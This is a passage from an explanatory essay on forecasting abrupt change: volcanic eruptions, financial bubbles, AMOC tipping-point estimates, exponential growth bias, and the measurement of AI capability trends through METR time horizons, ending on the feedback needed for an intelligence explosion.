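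It can be just as hard to predict when a steady trend will reach a threshold. The seabed at Axial Seamount, a volcano about 500 km off Oregon, rises as magma collects beneath it and sinks when the volcano erupts. In *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount*, Chadwick and Nooner (2025) describe how they forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead by assuming that it would begin when the seabed reached about the same height as at the start of the previous eruption. In July 2024, with the centre rising by about 25 cm a year, they forecast another eruption by the end of 2025. By October 2025 the rise had slowed to about 16 cm a year, with perhaps 20 cm to go. That would take fifteen months, instead of ten at the earlier rate. The volcano did not erupt in 2025. Their next forecast, for the end of 2026, relies on the number of earthquakes per centimetre of uplift. They admit that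 if they keep postponing the date, they will eventually be right without having proved much.

The dates of landslides seem easier to forecast than those of eruptions, partly because instruments on a slope measure the movement of the mass that will fall, while earthquakes are a less direct sign of what the magma is doing. Earthquake counts also vary by chance, and in simulations by Bell and colleagues they gave a wider spread of dates than strain measurements did. And a volcano's magma supply can change, as the slowing at Axial suggests. The size of the advantage is unclear because nobody has tested the landslide forecasts on as complete a set of cases as Boué and colleagues used.

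### Log-periodic waves and financial bubbles

Few real processes accelerate smoothly. Rock breaks in bursts, and prices in a bubble rise in surges with falls between them. Didier Sornette, one of the two geophysicists behind the 2052 population estimate, treats these waves as information about the date. His log-periodic power law model adds waves to the accelerating curve:

Ω(t) = A + {B + C·cos[ω·ln(tc − t) − φ]}·(tc − t)^m

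Ω is the quantity at time t, which for a bubble is the logarithm of the price, and tc is the singular date. A is the value that Ω reaches at tc, B sets the size of the underlying trend, and m sets how sharply the trend bends. With m between 0 and 1, Ω stays finite at tc but its rate of change becomes infinite. C is the size of the waves and φ shifts them in time. The waves shorten as tc approaches, and ω determines how quickly. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before, so there might be crests 8, 4, 2 and 1 years before tc. Someone who trusted the model could work out tc from the dates of three crests.

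Sornette explains bubbles by feedback among investors. A rising price attracts buyers, and their purchases make it rise faster. In his account, the date of the singularity is the most likely time for the bubble to end, whether in a crash or a slower decline.

The formula has seven constants, so it can closely fit many irregular series. In *LPPLS* (2025), Lei and Sornette fitted it to 109 past landslides, rockbursts, glacier collapses and eruptions, and it outperformed a plain power law. But the waves add three constants, which make past data easier to fit. Some statistical measures correct for this, but none can replace a forecast made before the event. All 109 cases ended in failure, so the comparison cannot show how often the formula would give a singular date for a slope that does not fail.

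In 2009 Sornette and colleagues began the Financial Bubble Experiment to test the model on events that had not yet happened. They first published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a string of characters that would change if the document were altered, and released the documents later. This prevents forecasters from rewriting a forecast or quietly dropping the failures, and it keeps the forecast from moving the market.

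A sealed forecast can still succeed by luck. Suppose that price falls large enough to count as the end of a bubble happen at random, once every two years on average. A randomly chosen six-month window would then contain at least one of them 22% of the time, so someone who issued 25 such forecasts would expect five or six successes without any skill. The number of successes can be judged only against the number expected from randomly placed windows of the same length, and only if the forecaster said beforehand how large a fall counts.

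Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, apply the same procedure to the volcano that Chadwick and Nooner watch. They had sealed twelve forecasts by 8 November 2026, with data up to 28 October, and will publish them after the next eruption. Their method has an advantage over extrapolating with a ruler, which always gives a date. If the fitted m is above 1, they conclude that no singularity is foreseeable from the data.

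The test has weaknesses, though. Lei and colleagues will set the statistical criteria for success only after the forecasts are public, which leaves room for the hindsight that sealing them was meant to prevent. They may also adjust the model along the way, provided they document the changes. All twelve forecasts concern a single eruption, so even a good result would be closer to one success than to twelve.

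### A date for AI from five series

Anyone can apply the same procedure to a series that has no known law behind it. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post, did so with five measures of AI progress and got a date in 2034, precise to the millisecond. The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a model processes per dollar, the time between major releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of recent research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Pedersen rescaled each series and fitted

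y = b/(tc − t) + c

with separate constants b and c for each series but the same singular date tc for all five.

The joint fit gave no usable date. It was always best when the singularity date, tc, was as late as the search allowed, and extending the search moved tc later. This means straight lines described the five series together better than any hyperbola with a nearby singularity, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost straight over the years with data.

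Pedersen then looked for the best date in each series separately and found one only in the count of papers. Exam scores, text per dollar and release times all fitted a straight line better. The Copilot series had just two points, and a curve with two adjustable constants fits two points perfectly whatever the date, so the series could not favour any date. The date in 2034 therefore comes entirely from the papers. When Pedersen removed them, the date moved to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series did not change it. A reader later found that three of the exam scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

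Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them heads for a singularity. Excitement is a fair description of what the series measures, since a count of papers shows what researchers are writing about rather than what machines can do. But it does not follow that machines are improving at a constant rate. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so they would flatten however fast the models improved. Pedersen also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of text per dollar, which implies exponential growth, so on that measure progress has been speeding up in absolute terms.

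The case for a hyperbola is weak even for the papers, because Pedersen compared hyperbolas with a straight line but not with an exponential. An exponential also curves upwards, so a hyperbola will usually fit an exponential series better than a straight line does, and will give that series a singular date. To tell the two apart, Pedersen would have to fit an exponential as well, or refit the hyperbola over a few years and see whether the date stays in 2034.

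## Do systems give warning before they change abruptly?

A plot of growth rates can indicate when an abrupt change will come only if the system speeds up beforehand. But lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents can stay much the same for decades and then move to a different state within a few years. To anticipate such a change, researchers look at how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, because recovery often slows as a tipping point approaches.

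### A ball in a flattening bowl

A system nearing a tipping point can recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. The system is like a ball in a bowl, and the disturbances are like small random knocks to the ball. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the slope of the bowl represents whatever pushes the system back to its usual state. In a steep bowl, the ball returns to the bottom quickly after each knock. As the bowl flattens, the ball returns more slowly and is still off-centre when the next knock comes. It therefore wanders further, and its position at any moment is closer to its position a moment before. At the tipping point, one side of the bowl has flattened out completely and the ball rolls away.

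Near the bottom of the bowl, the mathematics is simple:

dx/dt = −λ·x + random knocks of strength σ

Here x is the distance from the usual state and λ is the recovery rate. After a single knock, x shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) per unit of time. If λ and σ stay constant for long enough, then

variance of x = σ²/(2λ)

correlation between readings taken Δt apart = e^(−λΔt)

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and someone takes a reading once per unit of time, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the correlation between successive readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Measuring both helps because stronger knocks would also raise the variance, even if the bowl kept its shape, but would not change the correlation.

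The signal is weak for most of the approach. In the standard model of a tipping point, λ is proportional to the square root of the distance left to the threshold, which gives these values:

| Distance to the threshold already covered | Recovery rate λ | Variance compared with the start | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
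| 90% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

If conditions move steadily towards the threshold and reach it after a century, the variance doubles 25 years before that but does not reach ten times its starting level until the last year.

The variance also becomes harder to measure as recovery slows, because successive readings repeat much of the same information. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimate the typical error, as a share of the variance, at about √(2/(λT)), where T is the length of the record. With T = 50, the error is 20% when λ is 1 and 63% when λ is 0.1. With a record of that length, nobody could distinguish the 40% rise at the halfway point in the table's example from chance, and even the doubling would be borderline.

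### Evidence from real systems

The review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) made these signals widely known. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed that recovery slows near a tipping point. The review cites an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the shift 34 million years ago that left Antarctica under ice. The correlation between successive readings rose significantly before all eight. Variance in recordings of brain activity can also rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

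Warning signs are less reliable in financial markets. Price swings grow before some major events and shrink before others, and traders who find a reliable pattern profit from it until it disappears. Scheffer and colleagues also warn that recovery can slow before a smooth, reversible change. A rising correlation suggests that a system is becoming less stable, but it doesn't show that an abrupt change will follow.

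The best-known field test is a whole-lake experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2011). Small fish dominated Peter Lake in Michigan. Over three years the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, so that predators would come to dominate the food web. They left neighbouring Paul Lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

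This is better evidence than a study of old records, because the researchers caused the change and had a second lake for comparison. But it was only one lake, and they knew which change to expect and measured the water often enough to see it coming. The lead time of more than a year is also measured to the end of the change, while preventing the change would require a warning before it began.

Slow systems need much longer records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, looked for the signals in a detailed climate model while fresh water slowly shut down the simulated Atlantic circulation. The signals appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

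### When will the Atlantic circulation tip?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. It helps keep northern Europe mild. Warming and extra fresh water make the northern surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation could then collapse, because as it weakens it carries less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still.

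Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a stand-in that goes back to 1870, the sea surface temperature in a region south of Greenland. They subtracted twice the average warming of the world's sea surface to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and correlation, measured over 50-year windows, have been above their earlier range since about 1970.

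They then estimated when the AMOC would reach its tipping point. They assumed that it follows the standard model of a tipping point and that conditions have moved steadily towards the threshold since 1924. Under those assumptions, the square of the recovery rate should fall in a straight line, and their line reaches zero in 2057. This resembles the inverse-rate plot for landslides, with recovery in place of movement. Their preferred method, which fits the whole equation to the temperatures at once, also gave 2057 at first, with a 95% interval of 2025–2095. A reader then found a coding error, and correcting it changed the estimate to 2065 and the interval to 2037–2109 (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*).

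In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues replied that historical data cannot support such dates. They simulated 10,000 records from a system with no tipping point, in which the average drifted and successive random disturbances became more similar. Because the Ditlevsens' preferred method assumes that a tipping point exists, it gave a tipping date for every record.

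Their other main objection is to the data. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the temperature data set the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values close to the average. This makes early temperatures look steadier than they were, so variance seems to rise as measurements become more plentiful. With other data sets and other stand-ins for the AMOC, the same method gave dates from this century to beyond the year 4700, and sometimes no date at all.

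Ben-Yami and Morr returned to the dispute with a larger group in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the Ditlevsens' equation with a slightly more general one that allows a tipping point but does not require it. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well and predicted a smooth weakening with no collapse. They used it to generate artificial records and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The predicted collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century, although none of the simulated systems was going to tip. Three-quarters of the records also passed the Ditlevsens' test for rising warning signals.

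The table shows how much the answer depends on the choices behind it.

| Source | What was assumed | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | Twice the global warming subtracted | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | Global warming subtracted once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues | Ditlevsens' model, without a penalty on small values of one constant | not given | 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with revised code |
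| Morr and colleagues | Ditlevsens' model, with a milder restriction on that constant | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues | Measurement uncertainty included | not given | 2050 to never |
| Morr and colleagues | More general equation | no tipping | not given |

Researchers disagree about which of the first two rows to use. The Ditlevsens subtracted twice the global warming because that made their stand-in agree best with a few direct measurements of the AMOC. Morr and colleagues repeated the comparison and found no good reason for the doubling. They also found that the sea surface at similar latitudes in the Pacific has warmed at almost exactly the global rate.

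Other studies still put the collapse near mid-century. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) uses South Atlantic salinity to estimate a 59% chance (±17 percentage points) of collapse before 2050. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies machine learning to temperature and salinity and also predicts the transition before mid-century. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both extrapolate from sparse ocean records and neither method has a record of successful AMOC forecasts.

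Physical climate models generally put a collapse later. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of models, though with less confidence than in earlier assessments. In *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm*, Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) ran one model with very high emissions and found that a collapse was exceptionally unlikely before 2100 but had a probability of 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200. The model leaves out meltwater from Greenland, so the true risk could be higher.

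The critics have the stronger argument about dates, because a method that finds a tipping date even in systems that cannot tip gives little reason to believe the date it finds for the AMOC. Whether the AMOC has become less stable is a separate question. Ben-Yami and colleagues think slower recovery is still detectable after allowing for problems in the data, but Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens' temperature series no longer shows significant warning signals once two errors in its calculation are corrected. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) also challenges the common view that the AMOC has already weakened. A collapse is still not safe to ignore, because a range from 2050 to never includes dates that would matter to people alive today.

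### Random shocks

All these warning signals depend on the system losing stability slowly. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes this case from two others, in which a random shock or the speed of outside change pushes the system into a new state.

A large enough knock, or an unlucky run of small ones, can drive the ball over the rim of a bowl that has not changed. Recovery does not slow beforehand, so the usual warning signals do not appear. The average wait before the ball escapes grows exponentially with the depth of the bowl. It is roughly proportional to e^(2D/σ²), where D is the depth and σ is the strength of the knocks. If 2D/σ² falls from 10 to 5, the average wait becomes about 150 times shorter. An observer who knew the depth and the strength of the knocks could therefore estimate the risk, but as long as neither changes, the chance of tipping is the same every year.

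Shocks also limit how long a warning remains useful when a system really is losing stability. In the Ditlevsens' model of the AMOC, a rise in variance becomes detectable with 50 years of data only about 60 years before the threshold. By about 20 years before the threshold, the average wait for a shock to tip the system has fallen below 50 years, so the collapse may well come before the calculated date.

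*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated collapses of the AMOC with 50,000 simulations in which it survived. Gradual loss of stability, shocks and the speed of outside change could all contribute to a collapse. The usual warning signals overlapped heavily between the two groups and were statistically indistinguishable until shortly before tipping. Even with thousands of complete records of both outcomes, an observer would have struggled to predict from these signals which systems would collapse.

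### Change that comes too fast

Suppose the bowl keeps its shape and depth, but someone slides it along a table. If the bowl moves slowly, the ball stays near the bottom. A sudden pull over the same distance can leave the ball behind, outside the rim.

van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found this behaviour in a climate model. They raised carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level to about four times that level at three different speeds. At 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, the AMOC remained stable even after 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 ppm a year it began to collapse at about 2°C. The actual rise over the past decade has averaged 2.6 ppm a year.

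The difference comes from water density. Under slow warming, surface and deep water become lighter at the same rate, so surface water can still sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes lighter first and the sinking stops.

The 2°C figure is not a forecast for the real ocean. The model makes the AMOC too stable, so van Westen and colleagues compensated by adding a large artificial flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic. With a smaller flow, the AMOC recovered in a moderate-emissions scenario where it had collapsed with the larger one. Jenny Mecking, an oceanographer who was not involved, told Live Science that the study alone cannot establish a safe speed (*The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*).

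However, it raises a problem for anyone who replaces a tipping date with a tipping level. *Estimating the critical level of CO2 causing a collapse*, a follow-up by the Ditlevsens and two colleagues, combines seven stand-ins for the AMOC and puts the critical level at about 715 ppm. Carbon dioxide would reach that level in about a century at the present rate of increase. But in the slow simulation the AMOC survived about 1,160 ppm. If speed matters this much in the real ocean, no single level separates safety from collapse, and planners have to watch the pace of emissions as well.

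### Why past collapses make the signals look better

Most evidence for warning signals comes from systems that researchers already knew had changed abruptly. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this can mislead. Their title refers to a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the description of the culprit. This reasoning is flawed because even if few innocent people match a description, most of the people who match it may be innocent.

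The same mistake is easy to make with collapses. Among many identical bowls, none of which is flattening, chance alone will drive a few balls over the rim. Just before a ball escapes, a run of knocks in much the same direction carries it unusually far from the centre. Its variance rises, and its successive positions may become more alike. Someone who studies only the balls that escaped will see what look like warning signals and may conclude that the bowls were flattening. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings add that any unusually large excursion can produce this effect, even if the ball later returns.

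This weakens the evidence from the eight ancient climate changes, because researchers selected those cases knowing that an abrupt change had occurred. If chance caused some of the changes, the rise in correlation before them is not evidence that the signal can predict a change. The lake experiment avoids this problem because Carpenter and colleagues chose the lake before it changed.

False alarms remain a problem even when the signal is real, because collapses are usually rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes are about to tip, and a signal appears in eight of those 10 and in 10% of the rest. It will appear in 107 lakes, only eight of which are about to tip. Researchers studying past collapses would find that the signal came before 80% of them, but a manager who predicted a collapse after seeing the signal would be right only about 7% of the time.

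A proper test of early warning signals includes systems that survived as well as systems that collapsed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) compared honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that did not, and found no warning that a beekeeper could act on. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more collapses. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommend estimating this trade-off for the available data before relying on a signal. They found that reliable detection can be difficult even when the system follows the assumed model exactly.

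## Why do people and institutions react late?

Even when a trend is plain to see, people tend to misjudge how far it will go. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs that were growing exponentially, and most answers were much too low. Researchers call this exponential growth bias. The answers followed a simple formula:

believed value after t periods = α·κ·(1 + ρ)^(β·t)

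Here κ is the starting value, ρ is the true growth rate per period, and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 judges perfectly. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that α was 1 or slightly more in the earlier study and β was typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, a quantity that doubles ten times seems to double only twice, so people expect it to grow 4-fold when it will grow 1,024-fold. As the title indicates, showing people more data points did not help.

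### Guessing the spread of a virus

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the pandemic had closed the country's schools and non-essential shops. One group read that 974 people in a country were infected and that the number was growing by 26% a day, and had to guess without a calculator how many would be infected after 30 days. Other groups read that the number doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, or had to guess how long it would take to reach a million.

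| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

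Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600. The median guess of 15,000 is much closer to that linear estimate than to the correct answer. Questions about time produce smaller errors partly because of the scale, since an error of three days is equivalent to being wrong about the cases by a factor of two. But the share of students who underestimated the growth also fell by about half or more, which the scale alone would not explain.

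The students made an even larger mistake about the value of acting. Measures that cut daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 infections in 30 days, but the median guess was 8,600. People feel the burden of such measures at once but have to imagine the benefit, so an error of this size could easily weaken support for the measures. The students were also asked how much time the measures would gain before the millionth case. The correct answer was 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days when the question used growth rates and 50 days when it used doubling times.

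Being aware of the bias did not stop the students from showing it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a further analysis of the same experiment, Schonger and Sele report that 83% of the students given growth rates thought most other participants had guessed too low. In the same group, 90% had guessed too low themselves.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies with Americans in the same month. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third study, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the number 15 days ahead. Participants who first made a guess for every third day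 along the way gave final estimates 173% higher than those who predicted only the final number. They also supported distancing more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Graphs can also reduce the bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates were much more accurate on graphs with a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Plotting something that falls as the quantity grows, such as land per person instead of population, also helps. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that falling series considerably reduced the error, although only about a quarter of the people who worked with numbers extrapolated correctly.

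All these experiments tested exponential growth, so they don't show how people judge a trend whose doubling time keeps shrinking, but the errors would probably be larger. In the earlier example of a hyperbola, even someone without exponential growth bias would have expected a 2.7-fold rise instead of a 64-fold one if they assumed a constant growth rate. The usual remedies would also work less well, because a doubling time soon goes out of date and a hyperbola still bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. Plotting the reciprocal looks more promising, since for this hyperbola it falls in a straight line.

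Specialists can also underestimate a trend when its growth rate rises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra extended the exponential trend, added a little in case progress had sped up, and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative.

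### What a delay costs

Even if everyone judged the growth correctly, they would need time to agree on a countermeasure and carry it out. The response lag is the time from the first usable evidence of a change to when a countermeasure takes effect. If a process doubles every T months and the lag is L months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during the lag.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest AI time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days (a little over four months) if the trend starts in 2023. The table compares rates close to these with an economy growing 2% a year.

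| Response lag | Doubling every 35 years | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 2 years | 1.04 | 11 | 64 |
| 5 years | 1.10 | 380 | 33,000 |

A time horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, so anyone using the table needs to consider how harm depends on the quantity. But if the process must not reach a certain level, the lag and the doubling time determine the latest moment to start responding. With a two-year lag and a doubling time of four months, work has to begin when the process is at 1/64 of that level, or about 1.6%, when it may look harmless.

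The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public about eleven months later, in December. But if cases doubled every three days, 974 cases would grow to exceed the world's population in 69 days. A vaccine could help only if something quicker slowed the growth first, which is why Lammers and colleagues describe distancing as a way to gain time.

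Laws can take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI. In those more than five years, AI's time horizon would double nine times at seven months per doubling, growing about 500-fold. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so one could fairly measure the lag from then. It would still be 44 months, enough for nearly 80-fold growth.

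On an exponential curve, every month of delay multiplies the problem by the same factor, and there is no date after which it is too late to start. A hyperbola does have such a date. With k = 1 and R years left before the singular date, the quantity grows by a factor of R/(R − L) during a lag of L years. If the growth rate is 10% a year, ten years are left, and the lag has these effects:

| Lag, years | Growth rate when the response takes effect | Hyperbolic growth during the lag | Exponential growth during the lag |
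|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | none | no finite value | 2.7 |

For a lag of up to two years, the two curves are hard to tell apart. With a lag of ten years or more, the response takes effect only after the process has left the curve, so it cannot slow the approach or prevent the break, although it may still be of some use afterwards. For any k above zero, work on the response must begin while the growth rate is below 1/(k·L), where L is the lag in years. For a law that takes five years to take effect and k = 1, the limit is 20% a year.

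If measurements of the growth rate are uncertain by two percentage points, waiting for proof that the growth is hyperbolic takes up nearly three of the same ten years. If work then began on a law that took five years to come into force, about two years would be left when it did. By that point the quantity would be almost five times its starting size and growing by 47% a year.

### Measurements that fail when they are needed most

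The measurements that a response depends on can get worse as change speeds up. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and to do this it needs tasks that the model fails. By January 2026, few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. Cotra reports an estimate of 12 hours for one model, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR could not tell from this measurement whether the model was on the trend or more than half a year away from it.

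Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take longer to prepare. Someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to time it, and a reliable average needs several people. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the rest. Adding tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although both estimates used mostly the same models.

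The problem remained as of METR's update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

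A computer can check whether a program runs, but people had to read the test designs and judge their quality. As more of the remaining gap between models and people lies in such work, measurements become slower and more subjective.

Other researchers have questioned the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

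The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the date on which AI crosses a given threshold about five months earlier or later. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger experts for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

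Some of the best evidence is also confidential. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Governments and outside researchers therefore have to make decisions with less evidence than the company has.

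### The evidence dilemma

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, describes the choice facing policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence, but may entrench measures that do not work if they act early. More than 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

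The EU's AI Act shows the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting. The European Commission's 2021 draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for the general-purpose models that soon became the main concern, so lawmakers had to add such rules during the negotiations. If they had waited for ChatGPT before starting, they would have known better what to regulate but would have begun a year and a half later.

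The harm from waiting depends mostly on the doubling time. Suppose a government spends a year gathering better evidence before it begins a response that needs two years to take effect. If the problem doubles every 35 years, the extra year makes it 2% larger. If it doubles every seven months, the growth before the response takes effect rises from 11-fold to 35-fold, and if it doubles every four months, from 64-fold to 512-fold. The delay may still be justified if it prevents a useless law, but the evidence would have to improve the response a great deal.

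### When waiting is reasonable

Most problems that governments handle develop slowly, so their habit of studying a problem before acting is usually sound. The record of alarming extrapolations also supports this habit, since the 1960 forecast for world population and the later one for the Dow Jones index were both far too high for 2026. A planner who had responded fully to every such curve would have acted on many false alarms. Planners have to weigh the harm from doing that against the harm from reacting late.

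But some forecasts that look like false alarms fail to come true because people took measures to prevent the outcome. In Schonger and Sele's example, a country that slows the spread has about 13,000 cases after 30 days instead of a million. Someone who looked only at the outcome would think the original forecast was too high by a factor of 77, although it was correct about what would happen without the measures.

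*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the extrapolations for AI are already failing. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to find the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Naam attributes the gap to tests that favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy. This fits METR's own finding about judgement.

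The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data, and no model could meet its 80% threshold if more than a fifth of the requests were impossible. A 33-fold gap also doesn't by itself show that the trend is wrong. It equals about five doublings, so if AI improved at real work as fast as it does on METR's tests, it would be a little under two years behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if that difference in pace continues, governments have considerably more time to respond than METR's trend suggests.

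## Is AI progress heading for such a break?

AI could drive growth towards a singularity if better AI did more of the research that produces better AI. AI companies already use their models for this research. But this feedback is not enough on its own, because improvements also get harder to find. If each round of research adds less to research capacity than the round before, progress slows even when AI does all of the research.

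In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. New chips would probably arrive too slowly to help, so the acceleration would have to come from better software. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

### How strong the feedback has to be

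Suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the total amount of research done so far, and suppose that each time C doubles, better software makes the same chips r doublings more productive as researchers. Research per year is then proportional to C^r. Since each year's research adds to C,

dC/dt = a·C^r

This is the earlier growth equation with k equal to r − 1. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and has a singular date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling. So an explosion requires each doubling of research to yield more than one doubling of research capacity.

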